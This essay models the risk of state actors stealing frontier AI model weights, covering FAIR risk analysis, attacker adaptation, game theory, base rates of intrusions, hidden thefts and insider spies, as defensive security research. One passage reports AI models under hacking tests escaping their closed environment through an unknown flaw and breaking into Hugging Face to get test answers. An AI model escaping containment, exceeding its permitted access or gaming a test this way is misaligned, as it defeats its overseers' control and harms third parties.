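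The Open Group has more practical objections. If one category covers 1 to 20% and the next covers 21 to 40%, an analyst who believes the probability is between 15 and 35% can't assign it to either one. Category numbers can't be meaningfully multiplied, because a 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a 1. The top category may also have no upper limit. On the Open Group's example scale, "severe" means an average loss of more than $10 million a year. At the illustrative annual probability of 33%, thefts costing $31 million and $31 billion would both be severe.

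FAIR's main advantage is that analysts can use it to find where they disagree. If two analysts give annual probabilities of 10% and 60%, they can check whether they disagree about λ or p, and then whether that is because they view the attackers or the defences differently. If they still can't agree, the Open Group suggests running the analysis both ways to see whether the difference matters.

The tree also shows which factor each control changes. Cutting the number of staff who can reach the weights reduces contact. Visible monitoring may deter an insider, which lowers the probability of action, and requiring approval by two people raises resistance strength. With the illustrative figures, a control that halves p and a control that deters half the operations each reduce the annual probability from 33% to 18%, so the developer can compare them by cost. Controls that limit the damage after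 a loss, the Open Group's remaining category, are much weaker here than for most breaches because nobody can recall a copy of the weights.

The Open Group has two warning labels for low risk estimates. A risk is "fragile" if attacks are frequent and only a single control keeps losses low, as when a developer relies entirely on a cap on outgoing traffic. It is "unstable" if losses are low only because few people have attacked. That might describe a small developer with SL1 security whose next model interests a foreign government. Without the label, a reader could not see either condition from a low number or a green square on a risk matrix.

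None of this makes the inputs accurate. *Modelling cyber risk* quotes Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, as saying that modelling a bank's expected loss from a particular cyber event is "at best, a guess". JP Morgan has far more incidents to learn from than any AI developer has thefts. But FAIR does require analysts to write down their guesses, so other people can challenge them.

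### Where weight theft strains the method

Threat capability is a percentile of all attackers, and nearly all attackers are irrelevant to a well-defended developer. Suppose the states in the running example are spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles, and the strength of the developer's controls is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. Each operation has a 50% chance of success. If the analyst raises the lower limit for the controls to 99.5, the chance falls to 25%. The lower limit has to be 99.8 to produce the example's 10%. It is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish a control at the 99.5th percentile from one at the 99.8th.

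Percentiles on this scale also change when weak attackers join or leave. If 10 capable states are among 1,000 attackers, they make up the top 1%. If cheap AI tools then bring in 9,000 amateurs, the same states make up the top 0.1%, though neither they nor the developer's defences have changed. An analyst who kept the old percentile for the controls would miscalculate susceptibility.

Ranking the states only against one another would avoid this. It is unclear whether the Open Group allows such a ranking, because it describes capability in one place as a rank among similar attackers and in another as a position among attackers in general. But with only five states in the group, each step in rank is 20 percentile points, and the analyst still has to judge which of the five the controls would stop. It is simpler to skip both percentiles and estimate p directly for each class of operation, as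 FAIR permits.

The Open Group discourages analysts from concentrating on the most capable attackers because the chance of meeting one may be remote. That advice is sensible for an online shop but poor for a frontier developer, whose most capable attackers are also among those with the strongest reasons to want the weights.

The simulation also ignores that link between motive and capability. The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are independent, and the procedure above draws λ and p separately. But if a state decides that a model is vital, it may launch more operations and put better people on each one. If λ and p always rose and fell together, 90% of the results in the illustrative example would lie between about 8% and 85%, compared with 14% to 75% under independence. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies, though Bayesian-network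 versions of FAIR can represent them. Attackers who adapt to the defences are a more basic problem, because their operations may not have a stable frequency.

Under the Open Group's standards, an intrusion is only a threat event until somebody detects it, when it becomes a loss event. A spy who copies the weights and is never discovered has caused no loss by this definition. In the running example, if the developer eventually noticed one theft in four (an illustrative figure), the loss event frequency would be 0.1 a year instead of 0.4, and the annual probability would be 10% instead of 33%. A developer could also lower its estimated risk by switching off its monitoring. The FAIR Institute's 2025 definitions don't include the detection condition, and an analyst using the Open Group's version should drop it.

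FAIR also counts losses from the owner's point of view. The Open Group tells analysts to estimate secondary losses as losses to the organisation that owns the asset, not to anyone else. If a state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals' losses would count only to the extent that they led to losses for the developer, such as through lawsuits. Yet much of the concern about weight theft is about harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that whoever holds stolen weights would lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons that developers have to deploy a model safely.

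This limitation affects only the loss half of the tree. A government could combine the same annual probability with its own estimate of the harm to the public. The FAIR Institute says FAIR can also measure risk in non-financial terms, such as the probability that a mission fails. But a developer that follows the Open Group's version will spend only enough on security to protect itself, which may be much less than the public would want.

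### Published uses on AI

Nobody appears to have published a worked FAIR analysis of the theft of model weights. Most of the public guidance is for companies that use AI and covers what their staff or suppliers might do wrong.

The main document is the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, by Jacqueline Lebo of Safe Security. It describes an approach called FAIR-AIR, which the Institute classes as a best practice rather than one of its standards. The playbook lists five sources of risk from generative AI, including staff who use chatbots without permission, attackers who use AI, and building one's own foundation model, as frontier developers do. Its sample result, however, concerns employees leaking sensitive information through a chatbot, with a 5% probability in the next year and a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000 a year, which would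 be "moderate" on the Open Group's example scale.

The FAIR Institute's *What's New about Generative AI Risk?* uses "model theft" to mean something close to distillation, rather than copying the weights.

The FAIR Institute's other examples don't cover weight theft either. *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* covers the disclosure of confidential information and the generation of harmful content. Its presenters found it hard to say when harmful content counts as a loss event, for example if an AI tells an offensive joke. *Navigating the New Frontier* deals with AI bought from other companies.

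The nearest template for a weight-theft scenario is in the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 1*, which analyses an employee pasting source code into a chatbot. It defines that scenario by the threat (a non-malicious insider), the effect (a breach of confidentiality), the asset (source code) and the method (sending it to the wrong place). A weight-theft scenario could use the same four fields, with a state as the threat and the weights as the asset. Methods that face different defences would be analysed separately.

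Academic work has applied FAIR or similar methods to other AI risks. Enríquez extends FAIR beyond an AI system's information security to its fairness, accuracy, robustness and handling of personal data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from attackers who use AI, with factors much like FAIR's: the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the cost in dollars. It also estimates a separate probability of success for each relevant tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

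Its way of splitting the frequency would suit weight theft better than FAIR's split into contact and action. The four illustrative operations a year in the running example might come from two states that each try twice, or from one state that tries four times. The annual probability of theft is 33% either way. But if one state lost interest, the developer would still face two operations a year and an 18% chance of theft in the first case, and no operations in the second.

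## Whether deliberate attacks can be modelled as a frequency

A fixed yearly rate of operations (λ, or threat event frequency in FAIR) does not account for any reaction by spies to a developer's security. If the developer improves its security, they may well change how often they attack and by which route, whereas earthquakes strike just as often after a city strengthens its buildings.

The objection to treating deliberate attacks as random goes back at least to 1976, when Rasmussen commented on WASH-1400, a study of nuclear reactor accidents that assumed failures were random. For deliberate acts, Rasmussen wrote, "such an assumption is surely not valid". The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes this warning in its criticism of American terrorism models.

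### The argument

1. A frequency model predicts the benefit of a new control by lowering p and leaving attackers' choices alone, including how many operations they launch and which routes they take.
2. Capable attackers study the defences before choosing whether, when and where to attack.
3. A new control therefore changes their choices, and the prediction fails.

The first step is fairly easy for floods, because engineers can estimate from past records how often a river reaches a given flow, and building a levee doesn't cause more rain. The National Research Council found that the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS's) natural-hazard models were near the state of the art, but that none of the department's other risk methods were adequate for supporting decisions.

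The second step is plausible for states, since RAND assumes that an OC4 operation has a hundred people working for a year. It is less plausible for criminals who scan thousands of companies for the same flaw, so a fixed rate is a better model of their attacks.

An attack rate can be accurate for a year in which the developer leaves its defences unchanged and still mislead the developer about what a new control would achieve.

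Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an extreme case. Experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may not work, and carries out the third, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If the attacker instead always tries whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will be right. Both cases require the attacker to see the analysis, which a developer can keep secret, but an attacker can also learn about the defences directly.

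### Two routes to the weights

Suppose attackers can reach a developer's weights by two routes. An operation succeeds 30% of the time by the first and 25% by the second. The developer can either harden the first route, cutting its success rate to 5%, or harden both, cutting each to 15%. These figures are illustrative.

| Attacker's behaviour | No change | First route at 5% | Both routes at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
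| Splits evenly between the routes | 27.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Takes the best route | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Tries both, with independent results | 47.5% | 28.8% | 27.8% |

If a model assumes that attackers always split evenly between the two routes, the two plans look equally good, because each cuts the risk from 27.5% to 15%. If attackers take the best route instead, hardening only the first route cuts the risk from 30% to 25%. Nearly all the effort spent on hardening it is wasted, because lowering that route's risk to just under 25% would have been enough to send attackers to the second route.

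The running example assumes four operations a year, which is also an illustrative figure. At that rate, hardening the first route lowers the annual probability of theft from 67% to 45% if attackers split evenly between the routes, but only from 70% to 63% if they take the route most likely to succeed. Real attackers probably fall between these cases, because they don't know each route's exact chance of success.

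Records of past attacks can hide the same problem. Brown and Cox invent a history in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%. Elite attackers had made most of the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks, so the gap may partly reflect the attackers' skill. A defender who saw only the success rates would naturally strengthen the defences against A.

| Invented record | Type A | Type B |
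| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

For either group, B is about twice as likely to work as A. If stronger defences against A made every attacker switch to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. An analyst who estimates p from the fraction of past operations that succeeded, as FAIR permits, could make this mistake even with thousands of cases.

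### The dispute over terrorism models

Most of the literature on this problem concerns terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies adopted the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The three factors correspond roughly to λ, p and the loss from a successful attack. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most.

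Multiplying the average number of operations by their average chance of success can misrank developers when the two are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer has equal numbers of calm years, with one operation at a 2% chance of success, and tense years, with seven operations at 18% each. It averages four operations a year and a 10% chance, so the formula gives 0.4 thefts a year, but the true average is 0.64. A second developer that faces five operations at 10% every year averages 0.5, so the formula wrongly ranks it as the one at greater risk.

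The National Research Council (2008) reviewed a DHS assessment of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. Experts had supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen and target to choose. In a draft that DHS quotes, the committee objected that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, applies the method to the September 2001 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example isn't quite fair to the method, because any one combination of target and weapon should have a small probability when there are many combinations,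 and an analyst can add up the probabilities. A more serious flaw, which the committee also identified, was that the probabilities of terrorists' choices did not depend on how much damage each choice would do.

In its 2010 review, the National Research Council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information, but did not accept multiplying them as a way to calculate terrorism risk. Analysts can in principle handle correlation between the factors by estimating each one conditionally on the others. Feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the others, is harder to represent in a product.

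These criticisms are not fully independent. Brown and Cox both sat on the 2008 committee, and the 2010 review cites Cox's papers to support part of its argument.

### Updating the probabilities

Ezell and co-authors defended probabilistic methods in the 2010 article to which Brown and Cox were replying. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already made much of the case in a 2008 note for DHS. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows. The analyst can estimate the chance of attack given current defences and attackers, then revise the estimate whenever the defences change. They cited a study of airliners and portable anti-aircraft missiles that used decision trees to include the deterrent effect of countermeasures. They also considered relative judgements easier than absolute ones. For example, experts may not know how likely a radiological attack is, but many would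 agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one.

DHS also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations, but they wanted to supplement these methods, not replace them. The specialists were judging the approach in general, not the bioterrorism assessment.

Updating answers the objection if the analyst can predict the attackers' reaction. In the two-route example, the analyst would have to foresee that hardening the first route would send attackers to the second. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) reply that attackers often know more than analysts, who can't condition on knowledge they don't have.

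That reply goes too far, because an analyst can average over what the attacker might know. Brown and Cox do this themselves in an example with two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which saves 900,000 people if that plan is used, or lightly for both, which saves 800,000 whichever is used. If the attacker can't investigate further, it chooses B, and preparing heavily for B saves the most lives on average. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and switches to A. Preparing heavily for B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both saves 576,000.

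In the harder case, the defender doesn't know what the attacker can investigate, and the probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 30 or 40% depending on this. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across these possibilities is smallest. The defender then has to list the possibilities but doesn't have to assign each a probability. However, one far-fetched possibility on the list can determine the decision.

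### Attacker-defender games

A game-theoretic model calculates the attacker's choice instead of asking experts to estimate it. In the two-level version, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. In the two-route example, the defender would harden both routes to 15%. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending this version. A three-level version adds the defender's reaction to the attack, such as cutting the connection before all the weights have been transferred.

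The result depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the developer has one monitoring team, which lowers whichever route it watches to 5%. If attackers know that the team is on the first route, they take the second and succeed 25% of the time. If the team moves secretly and watches the first route with probability x, the chances of success are:

first route = 0.30 − 0.25x

second route = 0.05 + 0.20x

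The developer does best at x = 56%, where either route gives the attacker the same chance of success, about 16%. With these figures, which are again illustrative, secrecy cuts the risk from 25% to 16% at no extra cost.

An analyst who uses such a game needs to know every route, its chance of success under each defence, the attacker's aims and the attacker's information. This is realistic for a power grid, where the lines and substations are known. Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown works, have built more than 100 models of infrastructure networks, according to the National Research Council. But a software network contains flaws that nobody has found yet, so the analyst can't list every route, and omitting a route amounts to assuming that attackers can't use it. DHS was also right that these alternatives had to prove their value, just as probabilistic methods did.

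### Why a state would or wouldn't steal weights

To model weight theft as a game, we have to specify what the attacker wants. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, a RAND researcher, said that theft saves the thief the cost of training and might also give them years of advantage.

But a state will compare theft with its alternatives. It could distil the model, develop its own or use a free one that is nearly as good. A simple condition for attempting theft is:

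p × V > c + d × L

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing weights that are worth $1 billion more to it than its best alternative. The operation would cost $10 million, and there is a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost another $200 million. With these illustrative figures, the expected gain is $100 million and the expected cost is $50 million, so the state goes ahead. If distillation would get it most of the way, and the weights were therefore worth only $400 million more than the alternative, the expected gain would be $40 million and the state would not attempt the theft. This added value would also be low for a state without the computers to run the model, and higher for a model that the developer uses only internally, because nobody can distil a model they can't query.

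An attacker's adaptation can also help the defender. If the developer in this example cut p to 4%, the expected gain from an operation would drop below its cost, so the operations would stop and the annual probability of theft would fall from 33% to zero. A model with a fixed rate of four operations a year would put it at 15%. A state that valued the weights at $2 billion would still attack, perhaps with a larger team. Since deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of p, a developer may gain from showing that its defences are strong, even though it also gains from hiding where they are.

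Attackers also choose when to steal. Suppose a state has secret access that it can use only once, that next year's model will be worth three times as much as this year's, and that the access has a 50% chance of surviving until then. Waiting would have 1.5 times the expected value of stealing now, so a year without thefts may mean that an attacker already has access and is waiting. Nevo's main concern is misuse, and an attacker who wants to misuse a model has less reason to wait, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after a better one appears.

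If the running example's four operations all came just after a new model was finished, the annual probability would still be about 33%. But nearly all of it would fall in one quarter, so the 10% estimate for an average quarter would be too low for that quarter and too high for the other three.

An attacker's patience also changes p. Suppose four opportunities arise each year, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 20%. An attacker who takes them all has the example's λ of 4 and p of 10%. One who waits for at least a 15% chance acts about once a year and succeeds 17.5% of the time. Against the same defences, the annual probability of a theft is 16% for the patient attacker and 33% for the other. Brown and Cox conclude that the chance that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" is ambiguous until the analyst specifies when the attacker would act.

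### The chance of success given a determined attempt

The objection applies least to an estimate of the chance that a determined attacker of a stated class, free to choose its route and timing, obtains a usable copy within a stated period. After the developer hardens the first of the two routes, this chance is 25%, not 15%. To estimate it, the analyst needs to know the routes and the attacker's resources, but not how many states will try or why.

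*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) assesses consequences and vulnerability before the likelihood of a threat. An analyst who stops before that last step has a conditional risk, which is the risk if somebody attacks. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency instead in effect removed vulnerability, the factor that defences most directly change, from its grant formulas. It set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all.

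The conditional figure is the chance that a determined attempt succeeds. It leaves out how often attempts occur, so a developer couldn't use it alone to compare theft with other risks or to calculate an expected yearly loss. If the figure is 10%, for illustration, one determined attempt every 20 years gives an annual probability of theft of about 0.5%, and four attempts a year give 33%. Reported alone, the figure would exaggerate the danger to a company that no state wants to rob. It also wouldn't reflect the benefit of a control that discourages attempts without making them harder.

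A developer can publish the probability that an attack succeeds alongside annual probabilities of theft for several attack rates, so that readers with better information about attackers can choose among them. The National Research Council notes that short-term assessments can use intelligence about an enemy's intentions, while longer-term planning has to prepare for a range of possible attacks. An intelligence agency might therefore have grounds for choosing a rate for the next few months, but much weaker grounds for choosing one for the life of a data centre.

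## Base rates of state intrusion into technology companies

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable group of cases, called the reference class. It can't predict how attackers will react to a new control, but it gives an analyst a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular developer's defences. The calculation is simple:

annual rate = number of thefts / (number of companies × number of years)

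The base rate is the number of thefts divided by the number of company-years observed. If, for illustration, ten companies suffered three thefts between them in six years, the rate would be 3/60, or 5% a year for each company. The hard part is deciding which events to count, which companies to include and when the period should start.

### What state hackers have taken

The best-documented intrusions into technology companies come from company statements and government reviews.

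| Victim | State blamed | What the intruders took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2009 | China | Intellectual property that Google did not specify |
| RSA, 2011 | China, according to the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret data behind its SecurID login tokens |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Russia | Control of a software update, then data from about 100 companies and nine US agencies that had installed it |
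| Microsoft, 2023 | China | A key for signing login tokens, then email from 22 organisations |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Russia | Executives' email, then some source code |
| F5, 2025 | A state that F5 did not name | Source code and details of flaws not yet fixed |

All six intruders got into a network, but only two clearly took something the victim had most reason to protect. RSA sold devices that generate one-time passwords, and the stolen data helped attackers imitate those devices in a later attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The key stolen from Microsoft let its holders forge logins to customers' mailboxes. The Russian group that entered Microsoft through an old test account in late 2023 is known to have taken email and code, but no such key. F5 is a borderline case. Information about unfixed flaws in its products is valuable to a hacker, but the company found no sign that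 the intruders had altered its software.

The same distinction applies when the attacker isn't a state. According to The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026), an attacker used an employee's account to take source code and customer data from 1Password, but the vaults holding customers' passwords were unaffected. The equivalent for an AI developer would be the theft of its code but not its model weights.

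Two out of six is not an estimate of p, the chance that an operation succeeds, because the table contains only operations that got in and then became public. Serious thefts are also more likely than minor ones to attract a government review.

The count also depends on whether the analyst counts operations or victims. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that an attack on Google had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. An analyst could count this as one campaign or as at least 21 company-level events. Treating those events as independent would make the rate look much better established than it is.

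The cases from 2026 are harder to classify. The FBI disrupted infrastructure that China-linked hackers had used to steal data from American critical infrastructure and other sectors, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026). That campaign was state-linked but did not target AI developers in particular. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, is investigating possible Chinese espionage against its chief executive, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). Because the company is still investigating whether he was a target, this case does not yet count toward the numerator. None of these cases is a known state theft of model weights.

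### What the datasets leave out

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a list of publicly known state-sponsored cyber incidents dating back to 2005. Political scientists maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute dataset, which covers incidents between rival states. An analyst can use such lists to see which states attack which sectors, and by what methods.

Public lists of state intrusions can't give a base rate on their own, because they omit the companies that weren't breached. They also rarely show how many operations failed or how close a successful one came to the victim's most valuable asset. A rise in the yearly count could mean that states ran more operations, or just that more security firms published reports.

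Counts of known intrusions can miss most of them. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported that advanced attackers had successfully broken into contractors to US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment, at least 20 times in a single year. The committee attributed all of these intrusions to China. The command had known of only two. Turning even this unusually good count into a rate requires the number of contractors at risk. Twenty intrusions in a year would average 0.2 per company across 100 companies, but one per company across 20.

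### How far the reference class moves the answer

The table below uses only well-known public cases, so the counts are minimums. The five large firms are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

| Reference class and period | Event | Count | Exposure in years | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five large firms, 2009–2025 | A state takes internal data or code | 4 | 85 | 4.7% |
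| Five large firms, 2009–2025 | A state takes a most protected asset | 1 | 85 | 1.2% |
| Microsoft, 2009–2025 | A state takes internal data or code | 3 | 17 | 18% |
| Microsoft, 2020–2025 | A state takes internal data or code | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| NSA and CIA, 2009–2025 | Anyone takes closely guarded secrets | 3 | 34 | 9% |

(Microsoft's third case is the SolarWinds campaign, in which the intruders also viewed some of its source code.)

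The highest rate is more than 40 times the lowest, although every row is defensible on its own terms. The 50% comes from choosing the company with the most known cases and starting the count just before those cases began, both of which raise the rate. Still, a frontier developer may resemble Microsoft in the 2020s more than Amazon in 2009.

Intelligence agencies are a useful comparison because they take secrecy more seriously than any company. The three losses considered here are Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016, and the CIA tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Insiders were responsible for the first and third, and nobody has publicly proved that a state carried out any of them. The agencies face the most capable attackers, so a company that is a less attractive target could have a lower rate of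 loss. Still, the agencies' record suggests that good security alone won't bring the chance of loss close to zero.

Defence contractors hold designs that states want and, like AI developers, have many suppliers and employees. But a contractor's designs are usually spread over many documents, while a model's weights are useful only if a thief gets nearly all of them. So contractors are a better reference class for algorithmic secrets than for weights.

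For weights, the closest match is probably the theft from a large technology firm of one of its most protected assets, at 1.2% a year. That rate should be adjusted down because weights take much longer to move out of a network than a signing key, which is a tiny file. It should also be adjusted up because a developer has to load its weights onto many machines to serve customers, while a company can keep a key locked inside special hardware and use it there. The rate is based on one event, which is too little evidence to say whether the true rate is 0.5% or 5%.

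### Whether the count for AI developers is zero

The most direct reference class is AI developers. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights, but several incidents are close enough that whether they count depends on the definition used.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both incidents unauthorised people obtained a copy they could run, but neither was a state theft or began with a break-in at the developer. Any state could then download the weights, so an estimate of the chance that a state *obtains* them has to include leaks by others.

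The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in a closed environment with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face. They wanted the answers to the test, as Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. This was a real intrusion into a technology company, but not by a state and not for weights. (On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the models had also taken OpenAI weights.)

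Including distillation would change the count completely. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory behind the agencies' September warning, names six Chinese companies and states that the Chinese government was likely aware of their campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it directed them. An analyst who treated awareness as sponsorship and copying as theft would count at least four American companies as victims, since the advisory lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied.

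The record is less clear for algorithmic secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system and the 2024 charge against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors later accused the former employee of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The count of state thefts of algorithmic secrets is therefore zero or one, depending on whether a state must order a theft for it to count.

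### What a count of zero can show

Suppose four frontier developers have each operated for five years, with no known state theft of weights. Dividing zero known thefts by 20 developer-years gives a rate of zero, which is implausibly low. The 20 is illustrative, because the true exposure depends on which companies count as frontier developers and since when.

One remedy is to find the highest rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no thefts. If thefts arrive independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of none in n developer-years is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives:

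rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. With n = 20, the upper bound is 15% a year. Any higher rate would have produced at least one theft more than 95% of the time. Using 15% as a best guess in a calculation would be a mistake.

For a best guess, the analyst can start with a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. A common choice when there is little other information is the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate is proportional to 1/√r. After x thefts in n years, it gives:

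mean rate = (x + 0.5) / n

With no thefts in an illustrative 20 developer-years, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 2.5% a year, because it adds half a theft to the count. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would add a whole theft and double the mean to 5%. If the Google case counts as one state theft of secrets in those 20 years, the Jeffreys mean triples to 7.5%.

Instead of choosing one reference class, the analyst can use another class as the prior. If that class had a thefts in b years, the mean becomes (a + x) / (b + n). Suppose the analyst counts a year at a large technology firm as a quarter of a year at an AI developer (again, an illustrative weight). The four intrusions in 85 years then count as one in 21 years, and adding 20 quiet developer-years lowers the rate from 4.7% to 2.4%. Microsoft's three intrusions in six years count as 0.75 in 1.5 years, and the rate falls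 from 50% to 3.5%. The two estimates, which had differed by a factor of ten, now differ by a factor of less than two because the quiet years at AI developers count heavily in both.

All this assumes that a theft would have become known.

### Thefts that stay hidden

If only one theft in five becomes public, 20 developer-years with no known theft provide as much evidence as four developer-years in which every theft would have become public. The estimates are therefore five times higher.

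| Illustrative case: no known theft in 20 developer-years | Every theft becomes public | One in five becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound on the rate (rule of three) | 15% a year | 75% a year |
| Corresponding annual probability | 14% | 53% |
| Mean rate (Jeffreys prior) | 2.5% a year | 12.5% a year |
| Corresponding annual probability | 2.4% | 11% |

The rates are expected thefts a year, so they are somewhat higher than the chance of at least one.

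The running example assumes four operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success (illustrative figures). That gives an average of 0.4 thefts a year, or eight over the 20 developer-years without a reported theft. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.03%, so the example would be far too pessimistic for the average developer. If one in five became public, the chance would be 20%, and the example would be quite compatible with the record. The lack of reports counts strongly against the example only if more than about 37% of thefts become public.

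The one-in-five disclosure rate is illustrative but plausible. When Google announced the 2009 attack, only a few other targets, including Adobe, Juniper Networks and Rackspace, disclosed that they had been attacked too. With Google, those three make four of at least 21 targets, though some may have lost nothing. Transportation Command's figure of two out of 20 is lower still, even though it covers private reports to a customer rather than public disclosure.

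Some operations become known only because someone leaks them. Google did not know that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic between its data centres until Snowden's documents revealed it in 2013. The count above of four intrusions at large firms excludes this case. A CIA task force concluded in 2017 that if a state had stolen the agency's hacking tools and not published them, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

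Discovery can also take years. The SolarWinds intruders had been inside for more than a year when the security company FireEye, one of the victims, noticed them in December 2020. The Microsoft operation of 2023 may have started as early as 2021, according to Duo's summary of a report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed it. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, Microsoft at first assumed it was ordinary phishing. The board found that the company still did not know how or when it had lost the key.

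In Dean's scenario, China steals an American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month, which would be fast by these standards. If discovery usually takes two years, the latest two years for each of the four illustrative developers provide almost no evidence. Excluding those years reduces the exposure from 20 developer-years to 12 and raises the upper bound from 15% to 25%, even if every theft eventually becomes public.

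The theft of model weights may be harder to discover than the theft of keys. Using a stolen key to forge a login leaves a trace in the victim's or a customer's records, which is how the Microsoft theft was discovered. A thief can run a stolen model on its own computers without contacting the developer again.

Disclosure may improve for some developers. US rules require listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, though the Attorney General can allow a delay for national security, as happened with F5. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so the rule now covers it, but the company would still have to notice a theft before it could report it.

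### Spies on the staff

A developer can lose weights or secrets without a break-in, for example by hiring someone who uses a false identity. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes Anthropic's share-offering documents, which say that people using false identities have already applied for jobs there. This is evidence of attempts, but only weak evidence of how many such people a developer has hired.

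A possibly successful intrusion came to light in October 2026. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, employed since July 2025, with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven, and prosecutors did not publicly accuse any government of directing the alleged recording, so the case should be counted as an alleged insider attempt and not yet as a state theft.

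Dean supports his 0.5% figure for compromised staff by citing the Manhattan Project, where he thinks the rate was roughly the same among the 1,000 most important employees. If each person is compromised independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 people is compromised is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%.

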